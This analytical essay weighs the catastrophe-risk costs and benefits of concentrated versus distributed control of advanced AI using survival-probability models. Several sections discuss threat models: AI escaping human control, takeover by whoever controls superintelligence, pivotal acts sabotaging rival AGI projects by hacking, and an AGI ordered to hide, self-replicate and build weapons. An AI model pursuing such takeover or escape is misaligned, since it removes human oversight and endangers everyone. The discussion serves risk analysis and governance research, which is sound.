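# Whether Concentrated Control of Advanced AI Reduces Repeated Catastrophe Risk Enough to Justify Its Costs

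## What concentrated control of AI means and what it is meant to prevent

Concentrated control of advanced AI means that one company, state or coalition decides how people build and use the most capable AI systems, and can stop others from matching them. Under distributed control, several independent actors each have AI near the highest level of capability. If many actors have very powerful AI, any of them might cause a catastrophe this year, and if none does, the same risk is there again next year. The case for concentration is that a single holder might make each year safer. But people may get to choose a single holder only once, because an actor strong enough to keep every rival from catching up is probably strong enough to refuse to step down.

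In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on what very rapid AI progress could bring, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a burst of new technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly and keep it raised for many years. They add that technology can also protect people, for instance through germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors or systems that detect new pathogens early. The yearly risk might therefore fall without anyone holding a monopoly on advanced AI. Whether a monopoly is justified depends on how large the risk is, how long it lasts, how much of it a single holder would remove, and how risky it is to put that holder in place.

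### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that does about as well as a person across most mental tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, take the median human as their standard, while MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance above at least 90% of skilled adults. Superintelligence is well beyond either standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 used the word for an AI that thinks far better than people in almost every field they care about. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

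The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters when discussing monopoly. An actor with AGI has, in effect, as many competent workers as its computer chips can run, because digital systems can be copied perfectly, including their memory. An actor with superintelligence might also be able to keep everyone else out. But Genewein and colleagues maintain that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that physics and the theory of computation would still limit it. The definition of superintelligence therefore does not imply that its owner could dominate the world, which would require a separate argument about how long a lead lasts and what the leader can do with it in the meantime.

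Public usage is looser. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the executive order behind the change uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would probably include a spam filter.

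Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend, whoever those people are. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a dictator whose automated army and police force are totally loyal. Those machines are perfectly aligned in this narrow sense. Success at alignment would remove the danger that AI acts against its owner, but the owner could still use it to harm others.

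### Who holds control, and over what

The word "concentration" covers two separate questions, who is in charge and what they are in charge of. The holder could be a firm, a national project under government direction, a coalition of states or a world government. These would behave differently and answer to different people. A firm answers to its shareholders and to whichever state can enforce the law at its data centres. A national project answers to a government, and through it perhaps to voters. Coalition members can watch one another but must agree before acting. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two routes to global government. One country or coalition could grow stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to share authority because they fear a race.

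Concentrated control of AI can include control of a model's weights, the chips that run it, decisions about its use, and military force. Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware, so a single theft could end a monopoly based on weights alone. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and stop them at a border. But a chip embargo only slows rivals down, and does not affect what they do with the hardware they already own.

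American policy shows that a state can control these levers separately. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, recounts how export controls on advanced semiconductors let Washington limit access to the computing power that frontier systems need. In January 2025 the Biden administration also adopted controls on the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept the chip controls in adapted form. Meanwhile, private firms made more and more of the most important decisions about frontier AI.

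Military force could override other forms of control. Even a firm with the best model in the world can operate only if a state with an army allows it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an exception in which a company at the technological frontier builds its own automated military from scratch.

Market share is a poor guide to whether control of AI is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 figure that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Control in this narrow market is still distributed, though among very few actors, because each company could carry on without the other two and none could shut the others down. Political scientists call a world with one leading power unipolar and a world with several powers of comparable strength multipolar. An AI industry with one clear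 leader and the rest a year behind would be unipolar, but the leader would have concentrated control only if it could keep the others behind.

The singleton is at the far end of the scale. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, coined the term and defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. A singleton can contain a great variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that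 no participant wants but none dares to leave. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

Concentrated control of AI and a singleton can each exist without the other. One state might monopolise the best AI while its rivals keep enough nuclear missiles to deter it. A democratic world federation might let fifty firms build AI under common rules. Rival states with no common government could also agree on limits and inspections, which would address the same coordination problems without a monopoly.

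### People in control of AI, or AI in control

A group of people with a monopoly on AI differs from a single AI system in charge of the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish AI takeover, in which misaligned systems disempower humanity, from human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence". Much of the older writing on AI risk is about an AI system taking control. In the usual story, one system improves itself so quickly that it leaves every rival behind. Everything then depends on the goals it happened to have, and nobody gets a second chance to set them correctly.

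That reasoning fits human monopolies badly, though it is often applied to them. A government that alone held advanced AI could run several different models, withdraw one that misbehaved and use what it learned to build the next, and the government itself might be voted out. The hopeful version of the reasoning fits no better. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life, but this is no reason to expect the same restraint from a ministry or a board of directors.

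This distinction may not last. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI leaders had clashed over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reads him as separating machines that govern people from machines that take on more of people's work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubts that this separation can last in extreme cases. Giella quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If Wang is right,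 people with a monopoly on such a system would not actually control it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a more usable criterion in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegating to AI is not yet a loss of control as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. One could apply the same conditions to whoever holds concentrated control, as well as to the AI they run. That actor could keep all of these powers over its own AI and still leave the rest of humanity with none of them.

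### The catastrophes at issue

The argument concerns four kinds of catastrophe: deliberate misuse, war between powers armed with AI, accident, and AI that escapes human control. The severity of the outcome matters as well as its cause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and they insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of any of these. Unlike recoverable disasters, extinction can happen only once, so calculations of repeated risk exclude the years after it.

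War is the risk that most clearly depends on the number of controllers, since it takes at least two sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how new technology could lead to war. A leading military power that expects others to develop effective missile defences may feel pressure to strike before it loses its advantage. More generally, a leader that sees a challenger about to overtake it may prefer to fight while it is still ahead. A secure monopoly would remove both motives, although civil war and coups would remain possible within it. But trying to establish that monopoly could itself start a war. They also note that if the United States began clearly to pull away from China, China might have reason to use force to stop it.

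The risk of misuse also depends partly on how many actors control advanced AI. The concern is weapons that a small group might use to kill a great many people. An engineered pathogen could spread faster than any natural one and resist treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and a swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against. Each additional actor that controls the underlying AI might build such weapons. But customers might misuse the AI too, and a monopolist that sold access to a billion people would have about as many potential attackers among them as three competing firms would. Concentration helps because a customer whom the monopolist turns away has no other supplier to try, and no competitor can publish a comparable model for anyone to download. It does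 not prevent misuse by the monopolist itself.

An AI developer with no competitors can still have accidents. Sienicki and Sienicki treat organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways to disaster, and only competitive deployment, in which rivalry pushes developers into unsafe releases, requires more than one developer.

It is less clear whether concentrated control would prevent AI from escaping human control. With many developers, the least careful one may determine the outcome for everyone. Some people will also misalign a system on purpose, as the makers of ChaosGPT tried to do soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. A single developer could keep its models away from such people and would be able to wait. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that there is no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI, and if the methods all developers share are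 flawed, a single developer will face the same problem. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between the capabilities of AI and the capacity of developers and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it, though they concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. A monopoly narrows that gap only if the monopolist chooses to slow down or spend more on oversight, and it would be free to do neither.

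### The price, and why the evidence is indirect

Concentrated control has three main risks. The dominant actor could turn its power against everyone else. It could entrench its values or its rule so firmly that later generations have no practical way to change them, known as lock-in. And it could fail, through error or slow decay, with no independent actor left to contain the damage.

Nobody can compare these costs with the dangers above from direct experience, because no one has yet held a monopoly on advanced AI. The closest precedents are the few years in which only the United States had atomic bombs, periods in which one state dominated its rivals, and rulers who faced no effective opposition at home. The other evidence comes from mathematical models, experiments with games and simulated crises, and expert estimates. The precedents are all limited in the same way, because their rulers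 still needed other people's support. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters, who may abandon or overthrow them, and that AI able to run the army and the bureaucracy would end that reliance.

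## How yearly risk adds up and when a safer monopoly pays for itself

A yearly risk that seems tolerable over a decade may make catastrophe likely over a few centuries. Let h be the hazard, the chance of catastrophe in one year given that none has happened before. If h is the same every year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for T years is (1−h)^T. With a hazard of 1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century, so the cumulative risk is about 63%. With a hazard of 0.2%, the chance of avoiding it is about 82% and the cumulative risk is about 18%.

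Economists often work in continuous time, adding up the hazards and converting the total into a probability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12. The chance of catastrophe is then 1−e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is a little under 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

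### Several controllers at once

If n controllers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1−(1−p)^n. This is close to np when np is small. If p is 0.1%, two controllers create a combined yearly risk of about 0.2%, and ten create about 1%.

Sotos (2017) builds a model on this formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. A civilisation's median survival time in the model is about 0.7 divided by the combined yearly hazard, or roughly 70 years at 1%. Sotos counts two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge how many people might acquire the skill to do so with biotechnology, he counts the names on five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and finds almost 180,000. If ten thousand people could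 end civilisation and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so each year, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in ten years.

Some controllers may be more dangerous than others. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts an actor with six times the usual risk as six actors. Suppose four controllers each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and a fifth has a risk of 0.6%. Lowering the fifth's risk to 0.1% would halve the total hazard, from 1% to 0.5%, without requiring a monopoly.

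Rules that cap each company's risk separately let the total risk grow with the number of companies. Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may run, with 1% a month as its example. One company at that cap would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. With three companies at the cap and independent risks, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe would be 30%.

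But their risks are unlikely to be independent, since the companies may share a flawed alignment method. Suppose again that ten controllers each have a 0.1% risk, but that half of it comes from a shared cause that would strike all of them at once. The combined hazard is then about 0.55% instead of 1%. If the whole risk were shared, ten controllers would be no more dangerous than one. A monopolist using the same method would still face all of the shared risk, so concentration reduces the hazard less when risks are correlated.

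The formula treats p as fixed, but competition and the danger of war can raise p as the number of controllers, n, increases. The hazard then grows faster than n. It could also grow more slowly than n if controllers watch each other or build defences that protect everyone.

### The break-even condition

Now suppose that one actor takes control. Establishing that control carries a one-off transition risk, c. If the world gets through it, a residual hazard m remains every year. There is also a chance q that the new regime turns out to be permanently bad, and then the future keeps only a share λ of the value it would otherwise have had. If λ is 1, the bad regime costs nothing. If λ is 0, life under it is worth no more than extinction, and a negative λ means that it is worse. Over T years, concentration wins when

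(1−c) (1−m)^T [(1−q) + qλ] > (1−h)^T

The left side multiplies the chance of surviving the transition, the chance of surviving T years under the monopoly, and the average worth of the resulting regime. The right side is the chance of surviving T years under distributed control. Treating every such future as fully good favors distributed control, since several rival powers could all be tyrannies.

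In a purely illustrative case covering a century, m is 0.1%, c is 10%, q is 20% and λ is zero. The left side is then 0.90 × 0.905 × 0.80, or about 65%. The figure for distributed control is 37% if its yearly hazard h is 1%, so concentration is much better at that rate. If h is 0.2%, the figure rises to 82% and concentration is clearly worse. The two are equal when h is about 0.43%.

That hazard amounts to a 35% risk over a century. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* lists several well-known estimates of existential risk. Toby Ord gives one in six by 2100, the median answer at a 2008 Oxford conference was 19% for extinction, and Martin Rees gives 50% for the collapse of civilisation. With these illustrative costs, only Rees's figure would justify a monopoly over a century. Even then, nearly all of the risk would have to come from having several controllers of AI, but these estimates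 cover all causes.

The example also implies how many rival controllers there must be for concentration to justify its costs over a century, assuming a monopolist would carry the same 0.1% yearly risk as each rival. The minimum is five if the rivals' risks are independent, and eight if half of each rival's risk comes from a shared cause.

Most of the disagreement in the low-hazard case is about politics. With h at 0.2%, the chance of surviving the century is 82% under distributed control and 81% under the monopoly. The monopoly's score falls to 65% only because one in five surviving worlds ends up under a regime worth nothing. The break-even hazard drops to 0.31% if λ is 0.5 and rises to 0.71% if λ is −1, meaning the regime is as bad as a normal future is good.

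A monopoly does more good than harm only if it lasts long enough for the yearly reduction in risk, h−m, to make up for the one-off losses c and q. In the example, those losses take away 28% of the value, and making up for them takes about 0.33/(h−m) years. That is 36 years if the distributed hazard is 1% a year, and 328 years, longer than the United States has existed, if it is 0.2%.

The inequality counts only the state of the world in year T. If earlier years matter too, the monopoly does worse, because its drawbacks come at the start and its benefits build up slowly. Adding up the expected value of all hundred years raises the break-even hazard from 0.43% to about 0.8%.

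Having no rivals does not automatically produce m either. Gan separates the danger of having a given model in the world, which grows every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. A monopolist who only slows down makes the same advances over more months. That adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

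### With no time limit

A century is an arbitrary place to stop. *High risk, low reward* uses a model from Ord in which every period of human existence has the same value v, the risk r in each period never changes, and catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is the sum of v(1−r), v(1−r)^2 and so on without end, which comes to

V = v(1−r)/r

Thorstad calculates that the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

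His main results give the value of reducing the risk. Cutting it by a fraction f in the present period only is worth fv, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk for one century is thus worth the same as halving a 2% risk. It is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the people it saves still face a 20% risk in every later century. A permanent cut is worth (f/(1−f)) × (v/r), which can be very large but is smaller when the starting risk is high. At 20% a century, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

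A permanent monopoly lowers the yearly hazard for good but brings one-off losses. The same formula gives values in years when v is the value of one year. At h = 0.2%, distributed control is worth 499 years. A monopoly with a residual hazard of 0.1% would be worth 999 years, but transition risk and the chance of a bad regime reduce that by 28%, to 719. Concentration therefore wins at h = 0.2%, although it lost at the same hazard over a century. With an unlimited future and the same one-off losses, it wins whenever h is above about 0.14%.

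A temporary monopoly looks much worse on this model. Removing all risk for ten years adds exactly ten years of value. If distributed control then returns with its 0.2% yearly hazard, ten years of perfect safety would not justify a transition risk above about 2%.

The 719-year figure also depends on there being no other way for humanity to end. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (summarized on the EA Forum) that calculations about one danger often leave out all the others. Removing a single risk achieves less if something else is likely to kill everyone anyway. A background hazard of 0.16% a year that no controller of AI can affect would therefore eliminate the advantage of concentration. Over a fixed century, such a hazard would not change the comparison, because it would lower the chance of survival by the same proportion with or without concentration.

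If the yearly hazard stays constant, catastrophe eventually becomes certain under either arrangement. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if all future hazards add up to a finite total, so the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough to keep that total finite. A dominant actor that froze technology at a slightly dangerous level would therefore guarantee an eventual catastrophe. In the paper's basic model, advancing all technologies faster can reduce the total risk, because people spend less time at the dangerous levels. This result does not cover speeding up AI alone, but it counts against a monopoly that keeps the world safe only by halting technological progress.

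### If the danger passes by itself

According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, which goes back to Carl Sagan, existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, the comparison between concentrated and distributed control can reverse.

Suppose the distributed hazard is 1% for 20 years and then drops to 0.1% without any monopoly, perhaps because defences catch up. The chance of surviving the century is then 75% under distributed control, against 65% under concentration. Distributed control also does better with no time limit, yielding 835 years of value against 719. A monopoly would avoid only 20 years at the higher hazard, and in this example it would have to avoid 36 to break even.

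| Distributed hazard | Distributed control, 100 years | Concentrated control, 100 years | Distributed control, no limit | Concentrated control, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 37% | 65% | 99 years | 719 years |
| 0.43% a year | 65% | 65% | 232 years | 719 years |
| 0.2% a year | 82% | 65% | 499 years | 719 years |
| 1% for 20 years, then 0.1% | 75% | 65% | 835 years | 719 years |

A short period of danger improves the case for a temporary monopoly. If one actor held control for those 20 years and then gave it up, with no lasting damage, the chance of a good outcome after a century would be 81%, even with a 10% transition risk. But a temporary monopoly would beat distributed control only if the chance that the holder kept control permanently and ruled badly were below about 7%.

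Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a far shorter period of danger. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in that time, with most of the danger in the last three months and none afterwards. These are scenario numbers from the AI Futures Project, not estimates. If the danger followed this pattern, a monopoly that took two years to set up would come too late, and calculations about centuries of repeated risk would matter very little.

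Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. In a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he called the hypothesis that it will "probably false"; in the later version, he calls the arguments for it inconclusive. He points out that pessimists about existential risk blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. He thinks growing wisdom is too vague a reason to expect risk to fall manyfold. Space settlement would help against asteroids, but he thinks it would do little in the near future against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

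One of Thorstad's arguments applies directly to a world government. It would care for more people than any national government does, and might value safety proportionally more. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so the increase over either would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad allows for a twentyfold increase, which is the figure for a country with 5% of the world's population, and finds that even this falls orders of magnitude short of what the pessimists need. The case for concentration requires much less. In the illustrative case with no time limit, concentration comes out ahead if the monopolist cuts the hazard by a little under a third. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage them.

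Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, gives seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Several need no monopoly, such as cheap detection of pathogens, local production that can regrow after a disaster, and settlements in space. Others come closer to needing one. He expects aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and AI police to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Rival powers might set up such a police force together, but whoever could change its instructions would hold something like concentrated control.

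Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard could rise for a time and then fall, even if each new technology is dangerous in itself. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. Thorstad had objected to an earlier version of their model that consumption is not the main source of the risk, that safety technology can be dangerous too, and that real governments do not spend optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model withstands his criticism. The last objection still seems strong to me for rival states, since each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with everyone.

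The hazard could also keep rising. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs the world without reducing existential risk, and the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption. Extinction is then eventually certain, and quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan. The benefit of a monopoly that stopped this increase would grow each year.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Thorstad that the time of perils hypothesis need not be likely, because even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post from December 2025, Thorstad answers that the hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no reason to give that combination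 a probability as high as 1%. Chappell commented that his figure only illustrated how expected value works, and that a hypothesis can be unproven without its probability being negligible.

Their dispute matters a great deal for how much to spend on survival, but less for who should control AI. If the world would be equally safe after the perils under either arrangement, the value of that safe future multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The comparison then depends on the chance of reaching that future under a tolerable regime.

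David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research group, breaks the AI version of the hypothesis into 18 premises. Three of them are that aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely, that it can stop any misaligned AI, and that no bad actor ever controls it. If each of the 18 had a 50% chance of being true, and all were independent and necessary, the hypothesis would have a 0.00038% chance of being true. Bernard warns against taking this figure seriously, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. The premises are still useful separately for assessing concentrated control. Of the three premises above, the first two help determine m, and the third helps determine q. Bernard also asks which freedoms people would have to give up in return for the aligned AI's protection.

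### Uncertainty and the option to wait

Nobody knows h, and putting its average into the formula understates the chance of survival. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the distributed hazard is 0.1% a year and a 40% chance that it is 1%. Survival over a century is then 90% in the first case and 37% in the second, for a weighted average of 69%, which is better than the monopoly's 65%. Using the average hazard of 0.46% instead gives 63% and wrongly favors the monopoly. Sotos says that spreading p around its mean lowers survival. That is correct for differences between controllers, but shared uncertainty about how dangerous all of them are raises the overall chance of survival.

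Such uncertainty can also make a constant hazard look as if it were falling. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses this effect for AI systems that may fail partway through a task, where the average over tasks with different constant hazards appears to decline. Similarly, each year without a catastrophe is very slight evidence that the world is one of the safer kind. After ten such years, the 40% chance of the high hazard would have fallen only to 38%. Near misses, tests of AI systems and safety research would have to supply most of the information.

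Waiting for that information has value because people who keep distributed control can usually still concentrate it later, while a dominant actor may never give it back. In the same example, suppose ten years of research would reveal the true hazard, and people would set up a monopoly only if the hazard proved to be 1%. Waiting then gives a 78% chance of a good outcome over the century, compared with 65% for a monopoly now and 69% for never having one.

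Waiting can go wrong in two ways. Someone who is more than about 82% sure that the hazard is 1% should act at once, since the risk from ten more dangerous years would outweigh the value of the information. The chance to concentrate control may also pass. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If waiting raised the transition risk from 10% to 40%, the 78% would fall to 70%, barely better than ruling out a monopoly.

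People have estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war, the risk of catastrophe from AI and, in the economist Bryan Caplan's case, the risk of lasting totalitarian rule. The choice between concentrated and distributed control depends on how far h exceeds m, how much of that gap comes from independent failures or rivalry, and how many years the gap would last without a monopoly. The case against a monopoly depends on the transition risk c, the chance q of a permanently bad regime, and the share λ of value that would survive under it. The choice also depends on the length of future that counts, the background hazard that no controller of AI can remove, and how long people will still be able to choose either arrangement.

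## Arguments that many independent controllers lead to catastrophe

The yearly hazard under distributed control is an input to the break-even calculation. There are three arguments that this hazard is high, or will become high as AI spreads. The first is about inventions so dangerous that a world of independent states might not survive them. The second is that AI which obeys its owners will spread until one owner attacks the others. The third is that honest mistakes become more likely as more people gain the power to act alone. All three depend on how easily people can fend off an attack or contain a mistake.

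### Inventions that a divided world might not survive

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, so the hypothesis could be true even if there were no risk of extinction.

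The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and states follow their own interests, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

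Bostrom's four types of vulnerability differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | Example | How the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Among the billions who could destroy a city, some want to |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can wipe out its rival's arsenal by attacking first | A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack |
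| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter | Well-coordinated people misjudge a risk and go ahead |

A monopoly on AI would help most with type 2a risks, because it removes the rival, and less with misuse by customers (type 1) or accidents (type 0). Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible real case of type 2a, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a less careful competitor.

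Punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction (the "apocalyptic residual"), and reducing their number lowers the risk less than proportionally. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let an ordinary person kill a million people, everyone on Earth or some number in between. If each tenfold step in that range is about equally likely, halving the apocalyptic residual prevents devastation only in the few cases where the full number of attackers would cause it but half would not. Bostrom suggests that this would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. With a handful of independent AI developers, by contrast, halving their number roughly halves the hazard.

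He arrives at his remedy by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technological development is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing especially dangerous research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, only buys time. Secrecy fails because other scientists make the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere. That leaves policing good enough to intercept anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. Both are needed, because police cannot stop their own government from launching a first strike and a treaty between governments does not stop a lone attacker. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would put every other country in danger.

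To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors in real time. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A reliable version would take years to build, but people might have only hours or days of warning about a new danger, so he thinks they may need to build it before they know of any specific threat.

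Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance and world government, though he is often read as recommending both. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and only briefly lists the drawbacks of these measures, including a "single point of failure". His argument does not strictly require a world government. In theory, he writes, one superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. A monopoly on AI would meet that condition only if the holder could also watch and police the rest of the world.

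The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who has written with Bostrom and who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg estimates that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and says that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

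This is good evidence about the past, but AI could change the part about support teams, because an owner of AGI would have skilled labour without recruiting people who might refuse or inform the police. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because unlikely disasters that call for more governance are very hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that call for less. This problem applies equally to arguments for and against a monopoly.

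The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic, but he points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way because it covers all possible future technologies. He also argues that no technology is dangerous entirely by itself. Fire does less harm where people have fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws, and whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on people's immune systems. An invention that would be a black ball today might be a grey one in thirty years if defences are developed first. Bostrom accepts that the order of inventions matters, and wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they address. But he does not think this solves the problem if attackers would still have the advantage once technology is fully developed.

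Nielsen doubts that total surveillance would be worth its downsides and suspects that there are other solutions. He would still like to know whether a system could be designed to detect catastrophic plots while strongly guaranteeing liberty. He thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation is. If so, one body might conduct surveillance while many actors continued to own advanced AI.

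### AI that obeys its owners

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that developers succeed in making AI do what they want. He argues that this success could lead to disaster in five steps:

1. The people who run AGI projects build systems that follow their orders. This is probably easier than building systems that serve everyone's values, and these people prefer their own values anyway.
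2. AI improves gradually, so the first AGI is not strong enough to stop others safely. Researchers call an act that prevents anyone else from building AGI a pivotal act. Here it would mean sabotaging other projects by hacking and then watching for new ones, which might fail or escalate to nuclear war.
3. If nobody carries out a pivotal act, more and more people come to own AGI that can improve itself.
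4. Whoever attacks first probably wins. An owner could tell an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself more intelligent and develop weapons that no one can counter.
5. Eventually somebody gives that order, and the result is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, and the victims get no later round in which to punish the attacker.

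Commenters noticed a conflict in this reasoning. If striking first wins, the first group to own AGI should be able to strike before it has any rivals, and a strike that permanently stopped others would be a pivotal act. If no strike can prevent people from building new AI, a later attacker would not keep its lead for long either. The argument can survive this objection if the first group holds back partly for moral and political reasons. An attacker who accepts millions of deaths has options that a cautious government would reject, and the government might hesitate until such an attacker was ready. Herd revised his conclusion after the discussion and now expects the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if it is risky.

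If the revised argument is right, distributed control lasts only a short time before somebody takes over. The choice would then be between an early takeover by a leading project and a later one by whoever was most ruthless, and both would carry a transition risk.

Another objection is that deterrence could grow with the number of owners, since an attacker would face more parties able to notice the preparations and retaliate. But there would also be more potential attackers. Suppose each of n owners has a 1% chance per year of secretly preparing an attack, and each of the others has an independent chance s of noticing in time to stop it. The yearly hazard is then about

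n × 1% × (1−s)^(n−1)

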